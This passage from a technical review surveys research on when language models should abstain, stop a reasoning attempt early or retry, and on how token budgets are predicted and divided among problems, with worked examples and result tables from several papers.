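Kumaran and colleagues also told models to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was much more cautious than instructed. At 80% confidence, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was only about 46%. An operator who sets a threshold in the prompt should therefore measure how the model applies it.

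The models in these experiments answered with a single number and no reasoning. Nobody has yet used such experiments to show that a reasoning model gives up on a long problem because its confidence is low.

### Why a model answers when it should abstain

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They gave ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters a mix of answerable questions and unanswerable ones, such as questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer. Just before the first output token, they subtracted the model's highest score for a token that would begin an abstention, such as "I don't know", from its highest score for a token that would begin an answer. The model usually answers if this difference, called the margin, is positive.

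The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones. On those questions, the models leaned less towards answering than usual, but not by enough to abstain.

Each component of a model adds its own contribution to the margin. Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to every component and trained the gates to make the margin separate the two kinds of question better. They then pushed all the gates towards open, and separately towards closed, to see which ones resisted. The gates on about 5% of the components typically did, and the researchers call these components the commit-abstain circuit. Components that promote answering tend to be in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act mostly in the last fifth of the model, often too weakly to reverse the decision.

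The effects of amplifying each group of components support this account. Amplifying the components that promote answering raised the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 30% to 42%. Amplifying those that promote abstaining lowered that share from 30% to 20%, but it also raised the share of answerable questions on which the models abstained from 32% to 42%.

Removing components flipped 32% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3% the other way, the opposite of what we would expect if those components favour answering. The margin also became much worse at separating the two kinds of question. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these components also carry the information about which questions are answerable. That is plausible, but it means that "early components push towards answering and late ones push back" is too simple a description of the circuit.

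The circuit can still help determine when a model should answer. A small classifier trained on the circuit's contributions was right 81% of the time about whether to answer, compared with 69% for the models' own margins, and it cut needless abstentions from 32% to 13%. A classifier trained on the same number of randomly chosen components did no better than the models themselves, so the gain came from the circuit's components and not just the extra training. On two benchmarks not used in training, the average gain was about 7 points.

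Nguyen and colleagues studied only questions that have no answer and excluded wrong answers to answerable questions. Problems too big for a model's computational budget have answers, so failures on them belong to the excluded group. The models may have a similar weak signal for such problems, but it might come from different components or appear only after reasoning has begun.

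## Stopping part-way through an attempt

A system can also monitor an attempt while it runs and stop it once failure looks likely. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) derive a simple stopping rule and prove when it helps. Other methods use similar signals to detect when an answer is ready or another attempt is worth making.

### What the question can't reveal

From the question alone, a system can predict at best its success rate, as with the three attempts to factor 2019^8 + 1. Suppose that rate is 50%. After 1,000 tokens, half of the attempts have found a good method and have a 90% chance of success, while the other half have made a mistake and have a 10% chance. A right answer is worth 1, and handing the problem to a stronger system is worth 0.3. A system that decides from the question alone should make the attempt, since its average score of 0.5 is higher than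 0.3. A system that checks again after 1,000 tokens can hand over the attempts that have gone wrong, which raises its average score to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

The new information could be the effort the model has already spent without a result, expressions of doubt in its written reasoning, or its activations. The model's stated confidence looks less promising, because the Claude Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested became more overconfident as they worked.

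### When to quit

Davidov and colleagues treat the writing of an answer as a sequence of decisions:

1. The state is the question plus all the tokens so far.
2. At each state, the model chooses the next token.
3. The reward comes only at the end, and is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. The value of a state, V, is the average reward if the model carries on to the end. With these rewards, V is the chance that the final answer will be right.
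5. The model has one extra action, "abstain", which ends the attempt and earns a fixed reward r between 0 and 1. This is the value of the fallback, such as a person or a stronger model.

The rule is to abstain as soon as V falls below r. V depends on the model's final answer, not its current one, because the model may still change a right answer to a wrong one.

If the system's estimate of V is exact, this rule never does worse on average than always finishing. Suppose two systems run the same model with the same random draws, but one always finishes and the other follows the rule. They write identical text until the second one quits. If it never quits, they earn the same reward. If it quits at a state with value V, it earns r, while the other continues and earns V on average, which is less. Each stop therefore gains r − V on average. In the example, half of the attempts stop, each gaining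 an average of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, which raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.6.

The rule is also at least as good as handing over every problem immediately. If V is below r at the start, the system quits and earns r. Otherwise it does at least as well as finishing the attempt, which is worth at least r.

The guarantee no longer holds when the values are estimates. If an attempt has a true 60% chance of success but the system stops it because it estimates 20%, the system loses 0.3 on average.

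Davidov and colleagues also prove that their rule is optimal, but only for a model that gives the best possible answer to every question. Such a model would solve every solvable problem, so the result has little bearing on real models.

### When waiting is better

The rule can earn less than a simpler policy that checks V only once, at a fixed point. Suppose r is 0.3 and an attempt currently has a 25% chance of success. After another 1,000 tokens, that chance will have risen to 85% with probability 0.25, and otherwise will have fallen to 5%. The rule quits now and earns 0.3. If the simpler policy makes its only check 1,000 tokens later, it earns 0.25 × 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.4375 on average.

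The problem is that V is calculated as if the model will always finish, so it leaves out the value of being able to quit later. Calculating backwards from the end, as in a metalevel decision process, would include that value. Davidov and colleagues prove that the rule can fall behind a fixed checkpoint by at most the average amount by which attempts it has already stopped would have recovered above r by that checkpoint. Here that limit is 0.25 × (0.85 − 0.3) = 0.1375, which is the whole gap. A checkpoint before the first token can never beat the rule, and neither can a later one if attempts below r never recover in time.

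Each stop under this rule may also gain very little. If V falls by 0.01 per token, the rule stops the attempt when V is at most 0.01 below r, where stopping and finishing are worth almost the same. Davidov and colleagues prove more generally that the largest one-token change in V limits the gain from stopping an attempt after it has begun.

### Adding a price for tokens

These results look odd for a method meant to save computation, but the reward doesn't penalize token use. Without a penalty, a system with exact values loses no reward by letting every attempt run until just before it submits an answer, and only then deciding whether to stop. In practice, the rule still saves tokens.

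A price is easy to add. If every 1,000 tokens cost λ and the attempt needs another L thousand tokens on average, finishing is worth V − λL. The system should then abstain when:

V < r + λL

The earlier proof still works, because both systems have paid for the same tokens up to the point where one of them quits.

Suppose r is 0.3 and λ is 0.02. With 8,000 tokens left, the threshold is 0.46, and with 1,000 left it is 0.32. An attempt with a 40% chance of success should stop in the first case and continue in the second. Davidov and colleagues note that a nearly solved problem can be worth finishing even at moderate confidence, but they leave such cases to future work. They suggest letting r change during the attempt, and penalizing token use through λ has the same effect.

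The penalty per 1,000 tokens, λ, also determines how long to wait for a recovery. In the earlier example, suppose finishing would take 8,000 tokens. Waiting always uses 1,000 tokens and uses another 7,000 in a quarter of cases, for an average of 2,750. The expected value of waiting is 0.4375 − 2.75λ, which is higher than that of quitting immediately if λ is below 0.05.

### How the threshold affects accuracy

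Raising r makes the system abstain more often. A value below 0.3 is also below 0.5, so any attempt that stops when r is 0.3 also stops when r is 0.5, at the same point or earlier.

It also raises the minimum selective accuracy. If α is the share of attempts that stop and S is the accuracy of the rest, the average reward is αr + (1 − α)S. As shown above, this is at least r, so S must be at least r.

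In this invented example, 100 attempts have reached a point where their chances of success no longer change. They fall into five groups of twenty, with chances of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.

| r | Attempts stopped | Right answers | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 20 | 48 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 40 | 42 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 60 | 32 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 80 | 18 | 90% |

The introduction to *Knowing When to Quit* mistakenly reverses this relationship by associating a lower r with higher selective accuracy, though it correctly associates a higher r with greater savings. The paper's pseudocode and experiments agree with the derivation here.

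Selective accuracy can occasionally fall as r rises if attempts can recover. With r at 0.1, an attempt at 25% continues, and the system finishes it only if it recovers to 85%. With r at 0.3, the system stops that attempt at 25% and loses the successes that would have followed a recovery.

### Estimating the value, and the results

To estimate V, Davidov and colleagues trained a two-layer network on the activations in the model's final layer. They had the model finish many attempts and labelled every position in each attempt right or wrong according to its final answer. From these labels, the network learns to estimate how often attempts that look alike at a given point end in a right answer. It has about 10,000 parameters, so running it at every token adds almost no computation. Training took 10 to 40 hours.

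They tested two small models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on grade-school problems from GSM8K and competition problems from OlympiadBench. The table gives accuracy on OlympiadBench. Every method except the first abstained on 90% of the problems.

| Method | Phi-3 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 16% | 43% |
| Best method using only the question | 34% | 69% |
| Best method with one check, after 100 tokens | 33% | 75% |
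| Check at every token | 64% | 91% |

The last three rows cover only the 10% of problems that the system answered. Out of 100 problems, Phi-3 would answer ten and get about six right, compared with 16 if it never abstained. Qwen would get nine right instead of 43. If wrong answers carry no penalty, abstaining this often helps only when the fallback solves more than about 11% of the problems that Phi-3 passes on, or 38% of those that Qwen passes on.

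When the system abstained on 60% to 80% of problems, it stopped those attempts after an average of 16 to 34 tokens, or a sentence or two. At 90% abstention, the method saved 92% to 95% as many tokens as a similar probe that decided before the first token, and at 10% abstention it saved 63% to 86% as many.

A single check after 100 tokens does much worse than the full method, which is surprising if most stops come so early. This is probably because the full method keeps checking to the end, when the network can detect many wrong answers that looked promising earlier. Those late stops improve accuracy but save few tokens. Running the same network once, on finished reasoning, would show how much of the gain comes from late checks, but the baselines check only at the start or at one early point.

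The network's estimates weren't well calibrated. This doesn't matter if an operator sets the threshold by choosing what share of attempts to stop, because only the ranking of the estimates counts. On new problems, the share actually stopped was within about 1.2 percentage points of the target on average. An operator who wants to set r to the real value of a fallback would have to correct the estimates first.

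The network also worked on unfamiliar problems. A network trained on GSM8K did almost as well on OlympiadBench as one trained on OlympiadBench. But both language models tested generate far fewer tokens than current reasoning models, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method works over tens of thousands of tokens.

### Stopping once the answer is ready

A model can also waste tokens after it has solved the problem. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, give an example of a model that reached the right answer after 500 tokens and wrote another 452 before it stopped thinking. They found such extra steps in over half of the responses they examined. Some of these steps may still be useful checks, since the model can't look up whether its answer is right.

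The SAGE method searches over several chains of reasoning. In its usual form, it keeps two partial chains, samples four possible next steps for each, and retains the two results with the highest average log-probability per token. It stops when one of them reaches the end-of-thinking marker. An earlier token-by-token version raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 100 mathematics problems from 84% to 92% and cut the average response from 3,419 to 2,609 tokens. These token counts exclude text the search discards.

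To avoid running the search every time, the researchers used it during training to generate two of every eight practice attempts. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B originally scored 67.3% and used 18,342 tokens per response. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the score to 66.6% and the token count to 13,981. Adding SAGE gave the same 66.6% score with 10,052 tokens.

Huang and colleagues conclude that models implicitly know when to stop, but that ordinary sampling hides this. Their results show that models assign high probability to short chains that tend to be right, but not that a model can recognize a hopeless attempt. Searching for confident endings could also make a model end such an attempt sooner, with a wrong answer.

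### When further thinking loses the answer

Caldarella and colleagues distinguish verbose overthinking, which wastes tokens but keeps the right answer, from harmful overthinking, which loses it. To measure both kinds, they cut each chain of reasoning after every step and made the model answer immediately. Qwen3 scored 58.3% on AIME 2025 when it finished normally. Stopping each attempt at the first step that gave a right answer would have raised this to 91.7%. On GPQA, the score would have risen from 55.8% to 77.9%.

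No real system could achieve these scores, because finding the stopping point requires knowing the right answer. Qwen3 also averaged 372 steps per AIME problem, so it had hundreds of chances to produce the right answer in passing. Caldarella and colleagues argue that lucky guessing is not the explanation, because harmful overthinking was more common on open questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where guessing is easier. That is fair evidence, but a model can still mention the right answer as one of several candidates without a good reason to keep it.

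They also tried a rule that doesn't need the right answer, which stops once the model's answer has stayed the same for a set number of steps. These are averages for models that reason about images:

| Stop after unchanged for | Accuracy | Average steps | Right at some step, wrong at the end | Right at some step (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 66.5% | 17.2 | 10.1% | 76.6% |
| 5 steps | 64.3% | 8.9 | 18.4% | 82.7% |
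| 2 steps | 63.2% | 5.1 | 14.1% | 77.3% |

The rule cut the number of steps by about half or more and lowered accuracy by two to three points. Caldarella and colleagues also conclude that it made harmful overthinking more common, but the last column casts doubt on that. Stopping early can only remove steps, so on the same attempts it can't increase the share of problems that the model gets right at some step. The safer conclusion is that a stable answer can be wrong.

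### Deciding how many attempts to make

A system can also spread its budget over several attempts and adjust the number as it learns how hard the problem is. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, do this with a process reward model, a separate model that scores each step of a partial solution. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of independent attempts needed for a probability C of at least one success is:

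N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up

For a 95% chance of at least one success, the system needs 5 attempts if each has a 50% chance of succeeding, 29 if each has a 10% chance, and 299 if each has a 1% chance. This calculation assumes that the system can recognize the right answer among its attempts.

Park and colleagues found that existing process reward models often overestimate p, the chance that an attempt will succeed, especially for weaker models and harder problems. If p is really 10% but the reward model estimates 50%, the system makes 5 attempts and has only a 41% chance of success. To correct the estimates, the researchers had the language model complete each partial solution many times and recorded how often it succeeded. They then retrained the last layer of the reward model to predict a range of plausible success rates. The system can use a value near the bottom of the range,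 so that it rarely makes too few attempts. According to MIT News' *A smarter way for large language models to think about hard problems*, the method used as little as half the computation of existing methods, with comparable accuracy.

This method gives the hardest problems the maximum number of attempts instead of giving up on them. With a limit of 64 attempts and a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, the system would use all 64 for a 6% chance of success. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic, and that the system could instead say "I don't know" or use a stronger model. A penalty for each attempt would favor these alternatives. If a right answer is worth 1, another attempt is worthwhile only if the penalty is less than p, the chance that the attempt succeeds.

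### Trust the answer or try again

Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, built a controller that makes this choice after each attempt, using Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence. The model rates its chance of success before it starts and after each attempt. A small classifier, trained on 100 separate problems, combines the two ratings and decides whether to trust the answer or try again. On a retry, the model sees its earlier answers and its reasons for doubt but not its earlier working, because seeing that might lead it to repeat a mistake. If the model makes several attempts, a final call picks one without seeing the confidence ratings.

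The researchers tested it on 1,859 questions about science, programming and images:

| Method | Accuracy | Average attempts | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Model criticizes and revises its answer | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Four attempts, then a model gives the final answer | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Controller | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

The controller cost about $5.70 more than a single attempt for each additional right answer. It also beat the four-attempt method at just over half the cost.

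It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the confidence ratings. In a smaller test on 100 questions, the controller scored 47.0% and retrying at random with the same average number of attempts scored 45.7%, a difference well within the margin of error. The approach also may not suit other models. Of the nine that Cao and colleagues examined, only Sonnet 4.6 passed all their checks for discrimination and calibration.

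The gains came on questions where the model had low or medium confidence after its first attempt. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% in the low-confidence group and from 36% to 55% in the medium group, but fell from 67% to 64% in the high-confidence group. A system that abstained whenever its first answer looked doubtful would have missed those gains. But even with nearly the maximum number of attempts, the model got 58% of the low-confidence questions wrong, and the controller could not abstain.

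In longer runs, an agent must repeatedly decide whether to continue or stop. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that reviews the work so far, lists possible next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget, and then assigns one or stops. Its own model calls count towards the budget. With 100 calls per problem, or 1,200 for rebuilding software, it scored 3.6 to 4.2 points higher on each of four benchmarks than an agent that chose each step in a single call. Part of that gain may come from using more of the budget. When budgets were small, the calls used to decide sometimes outweighed the benefit. The controller also did worse on chess problems, where the runs that Dahal and colleagues examined suggest that extra checking sometimes made it abandon a right answer.

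## Predicting token costs and dividing one budget among several problems

A system that promptly stops a hopeless attempt can still waste a budget meant for several problems. An agent with thirty bug reports and a fixed number of tokens has to estimate how many tokens each report will take, choose which ones to attempt, and stay close to its plan. To do this well, it needs to know how many tokens it has and how many it has used.

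### Does a model know what it is spending?

A language model receives a token count only if the software adds one to its input. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, only two of the company's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, get one automatically. The software gives them the size of the context window at the start and, after each tool call, the number of tokens remaining.

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a test feature that lets developers set a token budget for a task on most newer Claude models. The software inserts a running countdown that covers thinking, tool calls, tool results and the final answer. In Anthropic's example, Claude has 100,000 tokens to check a program for security problems. It writes 5,000 tokens, reads a 2,800-token tool result, writes 4,000 more, reads a 1,200-token result and writes a 6,000-token report, which leaves 81,000.

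The countdown is advisory, and Claude may exceed it if stopping mid-action would be more disruptive than finishing. The ordinary token limit still cuts text off, but it applies to each request, and one task can take many requests. Developers, rather than the model, estimate how many tokens a task will need, using records of earlier runs. Anthropic advises them to run typical tasks without a budget first, then start with a budget that would have covered 99% of them.

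An effort setting doesn't give the model a numeric budget. Anthropic sets most Claude models to high effort by default, and Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 to medium. The setting also affects how many files Claude reads and how much it checks. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, Claude at lower effort is more likely to ask the user for more context than to use tokens working something out. Anthropic's *What does Claude's effort setting control* explains that Claude still adjusts the amount of work to the problem, and that the effort setting raises or lowers this baseline. OpenAI also says its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks across effort settings.

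In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) tested how much the effort setting changes the number of tokens a model uses. They ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B on six kinds of reasoning task at low, medium and high effort. On arithmetic, the average number of tokens was almost the same at every level. On tasks that needed longer reasoning, the average varied more with effort, but still much less than it varied between tasks. They conclude that training determines how many tokens a problem gets, and that the setting only caps the number.

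A ceiling would explain why short answers don't change, but average lengths are weak evidence that one exists. A better test is whether higher effort lengthens only the longest responses. The effort setting does matter on harder problems. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' routing experiment, GPT-OSS-20B cost more than three times as much at high effort as at medium on competition mathematics.

### Naming a budget and keeping to it

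A model can also set its own budget. In TALE, by Han, Wang and colleagues (2024), a model first estimates how many tokens a problem needs, then solves it with that estimate as its budget. SelfBudgeter, by Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), trains a model to write a budget before it starts reasoning. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026) point out in *TRIAGE* that with both methods, the model decides how long to work on a problem but never whether to attempt it.

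A budget is also of little use if the model ignores it. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta had three models each assign tokens to about 1,200 problems. They then told each model how many tokens it had assigned to the problem and called that number a strict limit, but didn't enforce it. Accuracy was low because the models ran without extended reasoning and most of the problems were very hard HLE questions.

| Model | Kept to its own budget | Accuracy, no budget stated | Accuracy, budget stated |
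|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.6% | 14.3% | 16.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 16.0% | 8.8% | 17.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6.0% | 8.4% | 13.3% |

All three models usually overran their budgets but still got more problems right. GLM 5.1's accuracy on AIME problems rose from 10% to 61%. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta suggest that the instruction reminds the model to be concise, so it commits to an answer before its reasoning drifts. A plain request to be brief might work just as well, and testing one would show whether the number matters.

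### Predicting the outcome at every budget

Separate software can make the prediction instead. CRATER, by Jiang and colleagues, uses the question text to predict the chances that an attempt will be right, wrong or unfinished at any budget up to 4,096 tokens. It uses competing risks, a method from survival analysis for studying events that rule each other out, such as deaths from different causes. Here the events are finishing with a right answer and finishing with a wrong one.

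Let h_R(t) be the rate at which attempts still running after t tokens finish with a right answer, and h_W(t) the rate at which they finish with a wrong one. Then:

U(B) = exp(−∫₀ᴮ [h_R(t) + h_W(t)] dt)

R(B) = ∫₀ᴮ U(t) h_R(t) dt

average tokens used = ∫₀ᴮ U(t) dt

W(B) is whatever remains. In this invented example, the rates stay constant at 0.6 and 0.2 per 1,000 tokens:

| Token limit | Right | Wrong | Unfinished | Average tokens used |
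|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 41% | 14% | 45% | 688 |
| 2,000 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 998 |
| 4,000 | 72% | 24% | 4% | 1,199 |

Doubling the limit from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens raises accuracy by 12 percentage points but adds only about 200 tokens to the average attempt, because most attempts finish within the first 2,000. Raising a limit can therefore add far fewer tokens than the size of the increase suggests.

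To estimate the real rates, Jiang and colleagues use a text-embedding model to turn each question into a list of numbers. They fit one set of weights for right answers and another for wrong ones. They also fit curves that let each language model's rates change as tokens accumulate. They treat an attempt that reached the 4,096-token limit as still running at that point, so it informs the estimates without counting as right or wrong.

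The researchers fitted CRATER to ten models' attempts at 1,400 competition mathematics questions and tested it on another 1,387. For every model, the rate of right answers rose early and then fell. For several, including Gemma4 31B, the rate of wrong answers eventually overtook it, so an attempt still running at that point was more likely to finish wrong than right at the next step. Removing the features drawn from the question text raised CRATER's average squared error only modestly, from 0.091 to 0.097.

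#### Choosing a model and a limit together

Jiang and colleagues used the predictions to choose among ten models and eight token limits for each question. Their router balances R(B) against the expected cost, which is the model's price per token multiplied by the average number of tokens used. They tuned it on other questions to lose at most one percentage point of accuracy compared with always using Gemma4 31B, the most accurate model.

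| Method | Right | Wrong | Unfinished | Cost saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 31B for every question | 97.3% | 2.4% | 0.3% | – |
| Fixed random mix that ignores the question | 96.4% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 20% |
| Average results on similar questions | 96.4% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 44% |
| CRATER | 96.4% | 2.5% | 1.1% | 53% |

CRATER's 53% saving is large, but a method that ignores the question saves 20%, and one that looks up similar questions saves 44%. CRATER's accuracy falls slightly, which raises its failure rate by about a third, from 2.7% to 3.6%.

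Jiang and colleagues set hypothetical prices based on each model's size and accuracy, and the savings shrank when they removed the link to size. The router usually kept the full limit of 4,096 tokens, so nearly all the benefit may come from choosing the model. The router also has to attempt every question. An operator could decline a question when R(B) is too low for every model, but the experiment doesn't test this.

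Jiang and colleagues also used CRATER to predict whether at least one of ten attempts would succeed. At a limit of 512 tokens, putting its predictions straight into the pass@k formula gave an average of 90%, but the real figure was 51%. This is the same error as applying the formula to a benchmark average. Suppose CRATER predicts 20% for two questions that look alike, but the true rates are 40% and zero. The formula gives each an 89% chance of at least one success, but the true average is 50%. Correcting for this hidden variation lowered CRATER's average prediction from 90% to 52%. An operator who skips the correction will run many retries on questions that the model can't solve.

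### Packing a budget

When several problems share a budget, tokens spent on one are no longer available to the others. Choosing which to attempt is a knapsack problem, named after the task of packing the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. If problem i is worth vᵢ points, has a chance pᵢ of success and takes cᵢ tokens, the agent should:

maximize Σ vᵢpᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ cᵢxᵢ ≤ B

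Each xᵢ is 1 if the agent attempts the problem and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an agent has 10,000 tokens and four problems worth one point each:

| Problem | Tokens needed | Chance of success | Expected points per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 20% | 0.20 |
| B | 4,000 | 70% | 0.18 |
| C | 6,000 | 80% | 0.13 |
| D | 9,000 | 90% | 0.10 |

The best choice is B and C, which use the whole budget and earn 1.5 points on average. An agent that starts with D, the problem it is most likely to solve, has enough tokens left only for A and earns 1.1. An agent that ranks problems by points per token picks A and B, has too few tokens left for C, and earns 0.9. With 11,000 tokens, the same agent would have chosen the best set, which is A, B and C.

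If D were the only problem, the agent should attempt it. Here it should skip D because the same tokens would produce more value on other problems. Whether a problem is worth attempting can therefore depend on which other problems share the budget.

The knapsack problem is NP-hard in general, but software can solve a case with a few dozen problems almost instantly. Estimating the costs and the chances of success is harder.

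### TRIAGE: planning thirty problems at once

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta tested whether models can make such a plan from the problems alone. They used 20 models, ten of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 30 configurations. The problems came from AIME, GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench and HLE.

1. The model attempts every problem once at temperature 0. This records a cost in tokens and a result, right or wrong.
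2. The researchers divide the problems into pools of 30. They set each pool's budget at a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the tokens that the model used on it in step 1.
3. The model reads the 30 problems and the budget. It writes a plan that lists which problems to attempt, in what order, and with how many tokens each.
4. The plan earns one point for each problem it gets right before the budget runs out.

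All problems are worth the same, so their values give no clue to their difficulty.

The researchers compare each plan with two references. The oracle knows every cost and result from step 1, so it takes the solvable problems from the cheapest upwards until the budget runs out. The random reference is the average score of 1,000 random orders. If V is the number of points, the plan's efficiency is:

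η = (V_plan − V_random) / (V_oracle − V_random)

For example, if the oracle earns 12 points and random order earns 6, a plan that earns 9 has an efficiency of 0.5, and one that earns 3 has −0.5.

Each plan gets two scores. In the advisory version, each attempt runs until it finishes, and only the total budget applies. In the binding version, each attempt stops when it reaches the number of tokens the plan allocated to it, and the full allocation is deducted from the budget even if the attempt used less.

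The advisory and binding versions can give very different scores even when the agent picks the right problems. Suppose the agent in the four-problem example chooses B and C but gives each 5,000 tokens. In the advisory version, B uses 4,000 and C uses 6,000, so the plan earns the full 1.5 points on average. In the binding version, C stops 1,000 tokens short because it can't use the 1,000 that B has left over, and the plan earns 0.7.

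#### Scores at half the budget

These are some of the efficiencies when the budget was half of what the model had used:

| Configuration | AIME, advisory | AIME, binding | GPQA, advisory | GPQA, binding | LiveCodeBench, advisory | LiveCodeBench, binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1, standard | 0.76 | −0.71 | 0.68 | −0.82 | 0.88 | −0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
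| Gemini 2.5 Flash, extended reasoning | 0.03 | −2.04 | 0.29 | −1.37 | 0.29 | −0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, extended reasoning | 0.41 | −0.83 | 0.17 | −0.94 | 0.23 | −0.92 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, extended reasoning | 0.19 | −0.36 | −0.11 | −0.69 | −0.80 | −0.93 |

Across the four benchmarks, 108 of the 120 binding scores were below zero, compared with a little over a third of the advisory ones. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning had a positive binding score on every benchmark. A plan that solves nothing scores −1 when random order earns half as much as the oracle, and many binding scores were close to −1.

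Al Nazi and Roy Dipta conclude that models are better at choosing problems than at setting budgets they can keep to. The main reason is that, under the binding rules, an allocation that is slightly too small loses the whole problem, while one that is too large leaves fewer tokens for the others. The attempts also appear to have used the standard prompt, which doesn't mention the allocation, so the models couldn't shorten their working to fit.

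The scoring makes the failure look worse than it is, because the random reference has no limits on individual problems even when the model's plan does. A binding score below zero therefore doesn't mean that the model's allocations were worse than random ones. A fairer comparison would apply the same rules to a plan that splits the budget equally.

Extended reasoning raised accuracy on most tests but didn't consistently improve the plans. A model can solve more problems without getting better at predicting which ones it will solve or how long they will take. When allocations were advisory, extended reasoning left the loss relative to the oracle unchanged or increased it in about half of the comparisons. When they were binding, it usually made results worse, because longer working was less likely to fit within the allocation. With extended reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on AIME rose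 from 28% to 62%, but its binding score fell from 0.07 to −2.04.

The table omits the HLE scores because they are hard to trust. Models solved only 1% to 8% of those questions, so many pools contained no question the model could solve. The main text excludes such pools, but according to the appendix they stay in the efficiency averages with a perfect score of 1, whatever the plan. This probably explains why several models seemed to handle binding budgets better on HLE than elsewhere.

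Al Nazi and Roy Dipta also conclude that planning skill doesn't carry over between subjects. That holds for most configurations, but GLM 5.1 planned well on all three benchmarks in the table when its allocations were advisory. Some of its scores are based on few problems, though. Without extended reasoning, it solved about 10% of the AIME problems, or three in each pool of 30.

#### Pools with impossible problems

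In another test, the researchers replaced some or all of the problems with unanswerable ones from AbstentionBench. When every problem was unanswerable, the best plan was to include none of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash left out about three-quarters of the problems, Qwen2.5 32B left out 40%, and Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B left out less than 8%.

Qwen3 32B was trained in reasoning and Qwen2.5 32B wasn't, so Al Nazi and Roy Dipta suggest that this training can make a model less sensitive to impossible problems. But the two models come from different generations and differ in other ways too. A model can also have a high exclusion rate because it leaves out many problems of every kind.

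The wording of the prompt can also affect the score. With three-quarters of the budget and extended reasoning, Qwen3.5 27B had an advisory score of 0.29 under the standard prompt. Two other prompts warning that some problems might be infeasible raised it to 0.42 and 0.48. Most other differences between prompts were small.

#### What one baseline run can't measure

TRIAGE counts a problem as solvable if the model solved it in a single run. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 30 problems and needs the same number of tokens for each. Even if those chances were known exactly, they would give no basis for choosing one problem over another, so the model's efficiency would be zero on average. The oracle would score 1 because it chooses problems using the results of the recorded run. Some of the gap between models and the oracle is therefore due to chance, which no planner could predict.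 Repeating the baseline several times would give each problem a success rate, and the oracle could then choose problems by expected points.

The AIME results also come from just two pools, and the researchers give no error bars. The models are no longer the newest. For example, TRIAGE tested Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic's documentation now lists Haiku 5.5.

The researchers argue that monitoring during the work can't repair a bad plan. Their experiment doesn't show this, because it never lets a model change its plan. An agent that returned unused tokens to the budget and replanned after each problem would probably recover some of the loss.

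### Giving the allocation to a scheduler

An operator could instead have a separate program divide the tokens. Brown, Muppidi and Shahout (2026) tried this in *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on GSM8K. To get a performance profile for each question, they generated 100 chains of reasoning and forced an answer after every 16 tokens, up to 256.

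They then trained two predictors that run before the model writes anything. One reads the model's activations and predicts the whole profile. The other reads the question, labels it easy, medium or hard, and uses the average profile for that label as its prediction. The scheduler gives every question 16 tokens, then repeatedly gives 16 more to whichever question has the highest predicted gain.

The best version gained up to 7.9 percentage points over an equal split of the same budget. Brown and colleagues report that this closed more than half of the gap between the equal split and a scheduler that knew the true profiles. When tokens were scarce, that scheduler gave most of them to easy questions and left hard ones near the minimum, which amounts to declining them.

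The three labels worked better than the detailed profiles at every budget. The scheduler that used activations beat an equal split when the budget averaged less than about 100 tokens per question and did worse than an equal split above that. Brown and colleagues suggest that small errors in a detailed profile can misdirect tokens, while an average for a whole category is more stable.

The labels weren't very accurate, though. The trained classifier was right on 66% of the questions, while labeling every question medium would have been right on 59%. OpenAI's o4-mini, given one example of each label, was right on only 42%. The budgets are also tiny, and like other one-step methods, a scheduler that adds 16 tokens at a time will never allocate enough tokens for a long set-up phase.

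### Training a model to budget a test

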